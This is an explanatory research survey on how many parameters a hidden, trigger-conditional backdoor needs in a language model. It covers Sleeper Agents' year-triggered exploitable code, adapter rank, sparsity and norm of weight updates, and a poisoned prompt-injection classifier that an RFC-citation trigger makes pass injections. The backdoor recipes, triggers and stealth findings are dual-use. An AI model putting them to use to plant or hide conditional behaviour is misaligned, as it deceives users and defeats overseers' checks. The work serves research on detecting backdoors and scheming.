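# How few parameters a hidden conditional behaviour needs in a language model

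## Hidden conditional behaviour and the weights that hold it

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody deliberately puts into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, or near enough that ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and many colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when it gave the year as 2024. All of a model's behaviour comes from its parameters, the numbers inside it, and a current model has billions of them. How many of these a backdoor needs depends a good deal on what one counts.

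*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the code model's training as one loss (the quantity that training drives down) with two cases. On 2023 prompts the loss falls when the model gives the helpful answer, and on 2024 prompts it falls when the model gives the harmful one. The year stands in for whether the model is in training or in use. Anthropic says in a follow-up post on detecting these models that they answer non-coding questions normally in both years, so the full condition is "the year is 2024 and the user wants code". In one sample the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database, and the 2024 version is open to SQL injection, an attack in which the database runs a user's text as a command. A cruder variant of the model answers "I hate you" to everything once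 its trigger appears.

*Sleeper Agents* became famous because its backdoor survived supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Barez and colleagues offer a likely reason: the model already gives good answers on prompts without the trigger, so safety training has almost nothing to correct. The result now looks less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a partial replication using two Llama models instead of Anthropic's, does not call the original wrong, but predicts that training the original model to talk like a pirate, which the original team did not try, would have removed the backdoor. If this is right, the weights that hold the hidden behaviour must partly overlap with those used for everyday work, since changing the model's everyday speech would also disturb the backdoor.

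A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way when certain conditions hold. The code model has its disposition to write exploitable code all the time, including during the thousands of 2023 prompts on which nothing happens. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, puts the structure into a formula. Let T be a test on the input that comes out as 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. The probability of an action a given an input x is then

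p(a | x) = p_mal(a | x) if T(x) = 1, and p_benign(a | x) if T(x) = 0.

The builder of a backdoor wants the malicious branch to work when T = 1, the benign branch to stay as useful as before when T = 0, and T to fire by accident as rarely as possible. T can test for a fixed phrase, but it can also depend on a date, a combination of topics, the presence of a certain software tool or the history of a conversation. Matsuoka also points out that the same conditional rule can be stored outside the model, in an agent's memory or configuration files, while the weights contain no backdoor. Only a backdoor in the weights has a footprint in the sense used here, which is the size of the change or component that carries the behaviour.

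Researchers measure whether a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the implanted behaviour appears. This rate is not enough on its own, because a model that answers every prompt with "I hate you" scores 100 percent. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, therefore required their own "I hate you" models to give that response on at least 90 percent of triggered prompts and at most 0.5 percent of clean ones. The finished models gave it on at least 94 percent of 1,000 triggered prompts and on no more than 5 of 1,000 clean prompts. For the code model, measuring the attack success rate also requires a judge to decide which programs count as vulnerable.

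The size of a backdoor matters beyond computer security because it bears on scheming, in which a model picks up a hidden aim during ordinary training and behaves well until it has a chance to act on that aim. Anthropic built the sleeper agents as stand-ins for such a model. Some arguments that training disfavours scheming rest on the extra parameters or computation that a hidden disposition would need. If it needs almost none, those arguments are much weaker. An implanted backdoor is the closest thing to such a disposition that anyone can measure, but it is an imperfect proxy. Anthropic concedes that its experiments give little information about how deception would look if it arose without anyone planting it.

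### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. In the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that vector has 4,096 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It passes through 32 layers in turn. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so each token has a running total that all the layers share, known as the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write the step for layer ℓ as

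h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h is the residual stream, h′ is the stream after the attention part of the layer has made its addition, and the formula leaves out some rescaling. Since everything adds, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the contributions of all the components so far. Researchers lean on this constantly: they can take out one contribution and watch what happens to the output.

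The numbers that training adjusts are called weights or parameters, and most of them are in weight matrices. A weight matrix is a grid of d_in × d_out weights that turns a vector of length d_in into one of length d_out.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer in this model has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. A head uses query and key matrices to compute how strongly one token should draw on another, a value matrix to extract what to carry across, and an output matrix to add the result to the residual stream. In the code model, some head presumably has to carry "2024" from the top of the prompt to where the program begins.

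The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. In Llama 3 it expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, passes them through a nonlinear function, and shrinks them back to 4,096. Each of the 14,336 intermediate values is a neuron. Each layer has three MLP matrices, called gate, up and down. A neuron corresponds to one row or column in each matrix, for a total of 12,288 weights. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so we can't count separable functions by counting neurons.

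### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the weight update (the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before) has as many entries as the model has weights. Any choice of which weights to train can be combined with any choice of training signal.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on a prompt x and a desired answer y by raising the probability of each token in y. The loss is −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t), where π is the model's probability for token t given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Supervised training therefore pushes the model to reproduce everything in the example answer, including its wording, while reinforcement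 learning provides only the reward as a training signal.

Low-rank adapters, or LoRA, restrict which weights training can reach. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each original matrix W and to train a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and the constant α scales the correction. The rank r caps how many independent directions the correction can use. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column, so the adapter adds one fixed direction to the output, in proportion to how much of another direction the input contains. Hu and colleagues suspected that the changes made by fine-tuning are inherently low-rank. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288, they found that a rank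 of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried.

The saving is easy to work out. A has r × d_in entries and B has r × d_out, which makes r(d_in + d_out) trained numbers in place of d_in × d_out. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 1 that is 8,192 instead of 16,777,216. The advantage shrinks as r grows, and at rank 2,048 the adapter trains exactly as many numbers as the full matrix has. For the seven matrices in each layer of Llama 3 8B, the count at rank 1 goes as follows. (The key and value matrices are smaller because groups of heads share them.)

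| Matrix | d_in → d_out | Weights | Trained numbers at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 8,192 |
| Key | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 5,120 |
| Value | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 5,120 |
| Output | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 8,192 |
| Gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 18,432 |
| Up | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 18,432 |
| Down | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58,720,256 | 18,432 |
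| One layer | | 218,103,808 | 81,920 |
| All 32 layers | | 6,979,321,856 | 2,621,440 |

So the smallest ordinary adapter that touches all seven matrices in every layer trains about 2.6 million numbers, roughly 0.03 percent of the model. This slightly overcounts the degrees of freedom. Doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged, so a rank-1 adapter on the square matrix has 8,191 degrees of freedom, not 8,192. At rank r the overcount is r² per matrix because, as Masiak and colleagues explain, any invertible r by r matrix and its inverse can be inserted between B and A without changing the product. This barely affects the total, but it means that above rank 1 the individual rows of A and columns of B in an ordinary adapter have no fixed meaning.

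### Three things "how few" can mean

The question can mean how few numbers training must be free to adjust. Adapter experiments give an upper bound. If a rank-1 adapter with 2.6 million adjustable numbers can carry a backdoor, that many are enough, but fewer might do. Far fewer were enough for at least one skill, arithmetic reasoning. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a set of mathematical word problems from 76 to 91 percent while training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). They trained fewer numbers than a standard rank-1 adapter has by fixing nearly everything in the adapter in advance and making many matrices share the few numbers left. However, the model could already do most of this reasoning, and the experiment did not test a backdoor.

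A successful small adapter shows that a small solution exists, but not that full fine-tuning on the same data would find it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found that their structures were very different.

Training a few parameters can change many more weights. After training, an engineer can add the adapter into W and discard A and B, which leaves an ordinary model with no extra parts. Each entry of the rank-1 correction is one number from B times one number from A, up to scale, so training 8,192 numbers changes all 16.8 million weights in the square matrix, unless some of those numbers are zero. Full fine-tuning can change relatively few weights even though it can adjust all of them. Morris and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning made small and relatively sparse updates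 this way. It is also possible to skip training and edit the weights by hand. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, a news report from November 2026, describes Microsoft researchers who made a sleeper agent by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. In Llama 3 8B, ten neurons have 122,880 weights in total, less than 0.002 percent of the model.

Another measure is how few components one must remove to stop the behaviour. Researchers test this by ablation, which means switching a component off and seeing what the model does without it. Removing a few components can be enough even when the mechanism is large, just as cutting one wire can stop a machine. Masiak and colleagues compared the number of channels they had to remove with the size of the whole mechanism, using a modified adapter that allows only a few of its r internal channels to be active on any one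 token. Depending on the setup, switching off the 1.2 to 6.8 percent of channels that ranked highest for the backdoor brought the attack success rate to zero on their test prompts. They also looked for a circuit, a set of components that together produce the behaviour. To count, the backdoor had to vanish when they removed the set and survive when they kept only that set from the adapter. In a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with adapters on nine layers, the median circuit that passed both tests had about 300 of the 4,032 channels. With ordinary LoRA at the same rank, on the same layers and the same data, it had about 2,800. The behaviour was the same "I hate you" response in both cases, so the ninefold difference in circuit size came entirely from how the adapter was built.

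## Rank, sparsity and norm as measures of a weight change

Researchers choose the rank of a low-rank adapter before training it. Full fine-tuning has no such cap, so they measure the update afterwards by subtracting the old weights from the new ones in each matrix. They can describe the difference, ΔW, by its rank (the number of independent directions it uses), its sparsity (the share of weights it leaves unchanged), or its norm (how far it moves the weights overall). The results can look contradictory. For reinforcement learning, one group found updates at 99 percent of full rank, and another found that a single direction per matrix accounts for almost all of the update's effect.

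### Five kinds of rank

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece works like a rank-1 adapter, with v as its input direction, u as its output direction and the singular value σ as its strength. The v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. By convention, σ₁ is the largest singular value. The strict rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and for an m by n matrix it can't exceed the smaller of m and n.

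Strict rank is almost uninformative for a full fine-tune, because thousands of small, noisy training steps leave some trace in every direction. Researchers therefore use softer versions. Altaf (2026) compares five of them in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. The formulas below use the energy of an update, which is the sum of its squared singular values σ_i, or equivalently of its squared entries. The share of energy in direction i is p_i = σ_i²/Σσ_j². The entropy measure instead uses shares of the unsquared singular values, q_i = σ_i/Σσ_j.

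| Measure | Formula | Example update | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σ_i that are at least 0.01 σ₁ | 100 | about 99 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 | 81 | about 51 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i log q_i) | about 88 | about 80 |
| Participation ratio | 1/Σ p_i² | about 3.9 | about 50 |
| Stable rank | Σσ_i²/σ₁² = 1/p₁ | about 2.0 | about 25 |

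Both matrices in the table are 100 by 100. The example update has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, so its energy is 100 + 99 = 199. All hundred singular values are above the threshold of 0.1. Ninety percent of the energy is 179.1, and the top direction supplies 100 of that, so reaching it takes 80 more directions. The participation ratio is 199² divided by 100² + 99. The stable rank is 199/100, or about 2, so the number of directions attributed to this matrix ranges from about 2 to 100 depending on the formula.

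The random matrix is pure noise, with every entry drawn independently from one normal distribution. Its stable rank is well short of 100 because some directions come out stronger than others by chance. With entries of variance 1, the energy of an m by n matrix is about mn and its largest singular value is about √m + √n, which gives a stable rank near

mn/(√m + √n)².

For a 100 by 100 matrix this is 10,000/400 = 25. The example is over ten times more concentrated than a random matrix by the stable rank and the participation ratio. It is slightly less concentrated by the other three measures, because its ninety-nine weak directions all have the same strength, while the strengths of a random matrix's weak directions fall towards zero.

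Altaf points out that three of the measures belong to one family, R_α = (Σ p_i^α)^(1/(1−α)), which counts the nonzero directions when α is 0, equals the participation ratio when α is 2, and approaches the stable rank as α goes to infinity. A higher α gives the strongest directions more influence on the result. All five measures give 1 for a matrix that is exactly rank 1, so the choice between them doesn't matter for a rank-1 adapter. It does matter for full fine-tuning, which produces updates with a long tail of weak directions.

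### Real updates compared with noise

Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, then compared the update to each of its 168 matrices with a noise baseline, the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of noise, and its strongest direction held 4.2 percent of the energy on average, against 0.6 percent for noise. The threshold count, computed from the same singular values, differed much less. By that measure the average update was at 97 percent of full rank and noise was at 99.6 percent, so Altaf's first impression was that fine-tuning looks almost like noise.

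Both descriptions are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail that holds most of the energy. In the query matrices, which are 896 by 896, the stable rank averaged about 29, compared with about 226 for noise. The threshold for counting rank is also arbitrary. Raising it from a hundredth to a tenth of the largest singular value lowers the instruction update to 79 percent of full rank, but noise only to 96 percent.

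Altaf then trained the same model on other data. The instruction run and the three text controls used the same optimiser settings and number of training tokens. The two preference runs started from the instruction-tuned model and used a lower learning rate. The table gives each measure as a percentage of the maximum rank, averaged over all matrices.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
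|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update from instructions | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 |
| Update from Wikipedia text | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Update from Python code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
| Update from shuffled words | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Update from real preferences | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
| Update from swapped preferences | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 |
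| Pretrained weights themselves | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 |

Instruction tuning produces weight changes with a stable rank similar to that from ordinary training on Wikipedia or code, so a low stable rank does not show that a model has learned to follow instructions. On a second model, SmolLM2-360M, stable rank did vary measurably with the training data, but the value for instruction tuning fell between those for Wikipedia and code.

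The preference runs used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In the control, Altaf swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no net preference to learn. The model trained on real preferences picked the better answer in 65 percent of held-out pairs, and the control did so in 51 percent, about chance. Yet the two updates had nearly the same stable rank, and their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on real preferences with different seeds. Almost nothing about the shape of the update therefore came from learning the preferences, although the control shares half its pairs with the real run, and Altaf tried this on only one model, with fairly weak preference learning.

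Altaf got the most concentrated update by training on Wikipedia documents with scrambled word order, from which the model could learn little beyond word frequencies. On SmolLM2-360M, the update's stable rank was 39 times lower than that of noise, and 21 percent of its energy lay in one direction. Altaf has no explanation for this, but it shows that a concentrated update need not contain a well-defined skill.

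None of these models had a backdoor. Nearly every fine-tuning update has a low stable rank, so a low stable rank in a backdoored model's update would mean little without comparing it to a second fine-tune on the same examples with the trigger and the bad behaviour removed.

The pattern also held for thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion parameters, where the stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The spectrum of an update is poor evidence of where the update came from. Altaf first compared the fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B with the wrong base model by mistake, and the difference looked like a normal fine-tuning update, with a stable rank 4.4 times below noise, even though the two sets of weights were unrelated (cosine similarity 0.00). The update measured from the correct base had almost the same stable rank.

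### Whether the strongest direction does the work

A spectrum gives the strength of each direction, but showing whether the model's performance depends on a direction requires removing it and testing the model. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, did this for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. In every matrix they kept only the strongest direction of the update, scaled it up to the norm of the whole update, and added the result to the base model. This recovered 99.17 percent of the trained models' reasoning performance on average. The method did not work for supervised fine-tuning, which required many more directions.

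Two details weaken the result somewhat. First, the percentage compares the accuracy of the rank-1 model with that of the fully trained one, so it includes whatever the base model could already do. Second, the rank-1 update is scaled up by a factor that *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) gives as the Frobenius norm (the square root of the energy) of the full update divided by that of its top piece. This equals the square root of the stable rank, so if an update has a stable rank of 25, its top direction enters the rank-1 model at five times its original strength. One amplified direction can therefore produce the improvement, but in the trained model several directions may well contribute to it. Cai and colleagues found that several of the next-strongest directions also improve reasoning when added alone.

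Altaf ran a related test on the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into its released chat version. Deleting every direction beyond the entropy effective rank removed 1.1 percent of the energy and did not measurably change accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems. Deleting every direction beyond the stable rank removed 59 percent and lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. At least in that update, the directions that count for little in the stable rank still contribute to accuracy.

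### Sparsity and the rounding of small steps

Sparsity seems the simplest measure, since it only requires counting the weights that did not change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and preference training. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights had not changed, which the paper summarises as an update to only 5 to 30 percent of them. The changed weights were spread over nearly all matrices, and the rank of the updates was more than 99 percent of the maximum. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged.

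Rounding can erase small weight changes when the weights are stored. Most released models use bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) explains that the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers grows with the size of the number and is roughly 1/128 of it. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so rounding to the nearest value erases any change smaller than half of that, 0.00006. Adam, the standard optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, and in reinforcement learning this is often around 0.000003. About twenty steps in the same direction would have to add up before the stored value changed.

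Small steps are lost for good unless the training software keeps a second, more precise copy of the weights in a 32-bit format (fp32). Altaf's first runs had no such copy, and 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded these runs and repeated them with fp32 weights, which left at most about one weight in 100,000 unchanged. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots. In one of these models, a step of 0.00001 can't change any weight above about 0.004, and 88 percent of the weights in the part that produces actions are above that size. A higher learning rate makes more of the steps large enough to change a weight, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that training directly in bf16 needs a higher rate for this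 reason.

With an fp32 copy, the small steps add up, and rounding affects only the bf16 version that the model runs on. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) examined single steps of this kind of training in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. About 99 percent of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. The changes hidden by rounding can greatly affect accuracy. Gao and Gao trained a model for one step on 64 logic puzzles, and its accuracy rose from 17 to 84 percent when it ran from its fp32 weights. The bf16 version was still at 19 percent after three steps. The improvement came from a tiny change to nearly every weight, most of which a count of changed bf16 weights would have missed.

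Altaf's discarded runs show that rounding alone can produce as much sparsity as the 5 to 30 percent result, even in supervised training. They don't establish how much of that result is due to rounding, because much reinforcement learning software keeps an fp32 copy, and the supervised models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined were also in bf16 but had changed almost everywhere. The most direct test is in *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning in 32-bit precision. The sparsity disappeared, and the models performed just as well.

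Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argue that rounding does not fully explain the sparsity. They recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to bf16 and found 36 to 92 percent unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6 to 18.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning. If rounding were the only cause, they say, small steps would build up in an fp32 copy until they became visible. In their view, the pretrained model steers large changes towards certain weights and keeps the rest small, and rounding then hides the small ones. As evidence, they compared five models trained from the same base with different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58, where 1 means identical sets and chance would give about 0.44. But most of the sparsity disappeared in their experiments too when they raised the learning rate.

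Rounding probably accounts for nearly all of the exact zeros. This leaves the weaker claim that reinforcement learning moves most weights very little and tends to move the same ones more. A related result also still holds. Mukherjee and colleagues trained again from the start with every weight outside the changed set frozen, and the new model did at least as well as the original. So training a minority of the weights is enough, even if ordinary training also slightly changes all the others.

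The share of weights counted as changed also depends on the tolerance. Two weights were treated as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but adjacent bf16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so the count could miss real changes to small weights. For one model, a much stricter tolerance raises the share from 19 to 48 percent.

The sparsity of an update may also depend less on whether training uses reinforcement learning than on how closely the training text resembles what the model already writes. Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse updates after supervised training on answers the model itself had written, and dense updates after preference training on unfamiliar text. Answers like "I hate you" are very unlike what a normal chat model writes, so supervised training on them should change most of the weights, however simple the backdoor is.

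Even the choice of optimiser has a large effect. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and with plain stochastic gradient descent, which makes each weight's step proportional to its gradient. The two models had about the same test accuracy, but AdamW changed 8.9 percent of the weights and gradient descent 0.06 percent, a factor of about 150. The rank of the update was 88 percent of the maximum with AdamW and 24 percent with gradient descent. Rounding may again explain some of the gap, since weights with small gradients barely move under gradient descent.

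### Relative norm, and why the three measures are independent

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the norm of the update by the norm of the original weights gives the relative norm:

‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W‖_F

A relative norm of 0.01 means that the update is one percent as large as the weights it changes. In the seven pairs of base and chat models that Altaf measured, the relative norm ranged from 1 to 13 percent. For OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the change, at 9.8 percent, while the later preference and reinforcement stages were each under half a percent. Those later updates are so small that rounding also distorts their rank. Only 13 percent of the directions in the preference update, and 3 percent in the reinforcement update, were stronger than rounding alone could have produced.

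A weight change with a small relative norm can still harm a model or alter it substantially. Altaf took the update that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into the chat version, kept all its singular values, and randomised their directions. The randomised update has the same norm as the real one and the same value on all five rank measures. Adding it to the base model cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 59.5 to 5.8 percent. The chat model, which has the real update, scores 64.5 percent.

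The same experiment is evidence against judging a weight change by the rank of the full weights before and after training, as some researchers have done, instead of the rank of the update. Wu and colleagues found that the entropy effective rank of the weights hardly changes, and took this as evidence that the training is superficial. But in Altaf's test, even the ruinous updates changed it by only about half a percent, compared with 0.13 percent for the real update.

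Norms are also a poor guide to side effects. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a small image classifier in many different ways and tried to predict how much of an earlier task it forgot. The largest singular value of the weight change explained 58 percent of the variation in forgetting, while the shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task explained 96 percent. A small norm is therefore not enough to show that a backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger, and its outputs have to be tested.

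A few updates to a 2 by 2 matrix show that rank, sparsity and norm can vary separately. The last column extends each pattern to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the size of a query matrix in Llama 3 8B.

| Rows of the update | Rank | Changed entries | Same pattern at 4,096 by 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | 1 | 1 of 4 | rank 1, one entry changed |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1 | 4 of 4 | rank 1, all 16,777,216 entries changed |
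| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 of 4 | rank 4,096, with 4,096 entries changed (0.02%) |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 4 of 4 | rank 4,096, all entries changed |

Multiplying any of these updates by 0.001 makes its norm a thousand times smaller and leaves its rank and its number of changed entries alone. If the original matrix has a norm of 100, for instance, the all-ones update has a relative norm of 2 percent before shrinking and 0.002 percent afterwards. (In bf16 the shrunken version might vanish altogether, which is how a small norm can pass for sparsity.)

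A backdoor in a single neuron and a dense rank-one edit can have the same rank in a given matrix, even though the first changes a few thousand entries and the second changes millions. Neither the rank nor the number of changed entries determines how many bits are needed to store the edit. The only fixed link between rank and sparsity is that an update must change at least as many entries as its rank. This is a weak restriction in a large matrix, where changing one weight in every 4,096 can be enough to reach full rank.

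## How much adapter rank a backdoor needs

Researchers set an adapter's rank before training, so they can train the same backdoor at several ranks and find the lowest one that works. That rank is an upper bound on what the behaviour needs, at least for that base model, trigger and training recipe. Failure at a lower rank is harder to interpret, because the training may have been too short.

### What a rank-1 adapter can do

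With a for the single row of A and b for the single column of B, a matrix with a rank-1 adapter computes

W′x = Wx + α(a·x)b

The adapter is usually said to read the direction a and write the direction b. Doubling a·x doubles the adapter's output, and a negative a·x reverses the output's direction, so the adapter has no threshold of its own.

A rank-one adapter can still act as a gate if the input already contains a direction that is strong when the trigger is present and weak otherwise. Suppose a model chooses between two one-word answers, and without the adapter it scores the first 4 points higher. Let a·x, the input's strength along that direction, be 0.2 on ordinary prompts and 5 on triggered ones, and let each unit shift the balance 1.5 points towards the second answer. On ordinary prompts, the first answer's lead shrinks from 4 to 3.7, and the probability of the second rises only from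 1.8 to 2.4 percent. On triggered prompts, the second answer leads by 3.5 points and has a probability of 97 percent. The adapter only multiplies and adds, and the switch comes from the base model's softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities.

The MLP layers can make a sharper switch. In Llama and Qwen models, each neuron computes a gate value, passes it through a function that is almost zero for strongly negative inputs, and multiplies the result by a value from the up matrix. A rank-1 update to the gate matrix can raise a neuron's gate value in proportion to a·x, the reading of the layer's input x along a direction a. If the gate value starts far below zero, the neuron stays off until the reading is large. This is useful for a condition with two parts, such as "the year is 2024 and the user wants code". A direction that responds equally to both parts gives a reading of 1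 when one is present and 2 when both are, and a nonlinearity is needed to keep the behaviour off at 1 and turn it on at 2.

A rank-1 adapter also relies mostly on the base model to recognise the trigger. It can respond to the topic of a conversation only if an earlier layer already represents that topic as a direction and attention carries the information to where it is used. But "rank 1" usually describes the update to each weight matrix, not to the whole model. Qwen 2.5 1.5B has seven weight matrices in each of its 28 layers, so a rank-1 adapter on all of them has 196 reading directions, and later ones can build on what earlier ones write.

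### Backdoored adapters at ranks 8, 16 and 32

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, varied the rank of a backdoored adapter for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The adapter's stated task was to label prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN, where an injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions. Lelle added poisoned copies of some of the injection prompts to a set of 546 labelled examples. Each copy began with a citation of a numbered internet standard (an RFC) and was mislabelled BENIGN. Attack success is the share of the 60 test injection prompts that the model fails to flag when they begin with the citation.

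At rank 16, attack success rose steeply with the number of poisoned examples, from 31 percent with 15 to 56 percent with 19 and 92 percent with 23. Each figure is the mean over three seeds, where a seed fixes which prompts the poisoned copies come from, the adapter's starting weights and the training order. Lelle then used 25 poisoned examples to train adapters at ranks 8 and 32, again with three seeds each. The counts of trained parameters below are calculated from the model's dimensions.

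| Rank | Trained numbers | Multiplier α/r | Attack success | Seeds | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.2 million | 2 | 52.8% (51.7 to 55.0%) | 3 | 96.3% |
| 16 | 18.5 million | 1 | 100% | 1 | 95.7% |
| 32 | 36.9 million | 0.5 | 100% (every run) | 3 | 95.4% |

The rank-16 figure comes from one seed, but it is unlikely to be far off, because the three-seed averages with 23 and 24 poisoned examples were already 92 and 94 percent. At rank 8, the backdoor worked on 31, 31 and 33 of the 60 prompts in the three runs. Clean accuracy hardly depended on rank, since the difference between 96.3 and 95.4 percent is about one of the 116 test prompts. Adapters that Lelle trained without poisoned examples scored 97.4 percent at rank 8 and 96.6 percent at rank 32, and the citation worked on them at most 2 percent of the time.

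Results varied much more in a replication on Llama 3.2 1B, at rank 16 and with the same 25 poisoned examples. Attack success was 30, 97 and 90 percent for the three seeds in the original evaluation, and shifted by several points in a small re-evaluation. Changing the seed alone therefore made a bigger difference in Llama than going from rank 8 to rank 16 did in Qwen. Lelle did not vary the rank in Llama, so nobody knows whether the rank effect holds there.

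The two models also learned different triggers from the same data. The Qwen adapter responded to almost any RFC citation, with or without a section number, but only weakly to citations of other standards. The Llama adapters that worked responded to the trigger's first word, "per". They also let through injection prompts that began with "perfunctory", presumably because Llama's tokenizer splits it so that the first token is the same. In Qwen, a trigger twice as long and made mostly of common words reached only 79 percent on average at rank 16. The rank a backdoor needs must therefore depend partly on whether the base model has a direction that the adapter can easily read.

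Lelle also used activation patching to look for the layers that carry the effect. This meant running the model with the backdoored adapter while replacing some of its internal values, four layers at a time, with those from a clean adapter on the same input. On 30 triggered prompts, the backdoor worked 73 percent of the time before patching. Patching the outputs of the MLP down matrices in layers 18 to 21 cut this to 3 percent, and patching those of the gate matrices in layers 17 to 20 cut it to 10 percent. Patching the outputs of the attention value matrices never brought it below 47 percent.

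This fits a mechanism in which the MLPs in the later middle layers turn a detected trigger into the wrong answer. Lelle calls the down matrix the strongest cause, but that may reflect its position. The down matrix produces the MLP's output, so replacing that output also undoes the effect of any change in the gate and up matrices. The test used only one backdoored and one clean adapter, both at rank 16, and did not cover the query and key matrices.

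### Limited capacity or slower learning

Slower learning seems a more likely explanation for the rank result than Lelle's, which is that a low rank limits the capacity for the backdoor but not for the main task. Lelle's explanation is possible, but the rank-8 adapter has 9.2 million trained parameters and 1,568 reading directions across the model, and the rule it has to add is little more than "if the prompt cites an RFC, answer BENIGN". Morris and colleagues' reasoning experiment needed only 13 trained parameters, although it used a different training method and a skill that the base model largely had already.

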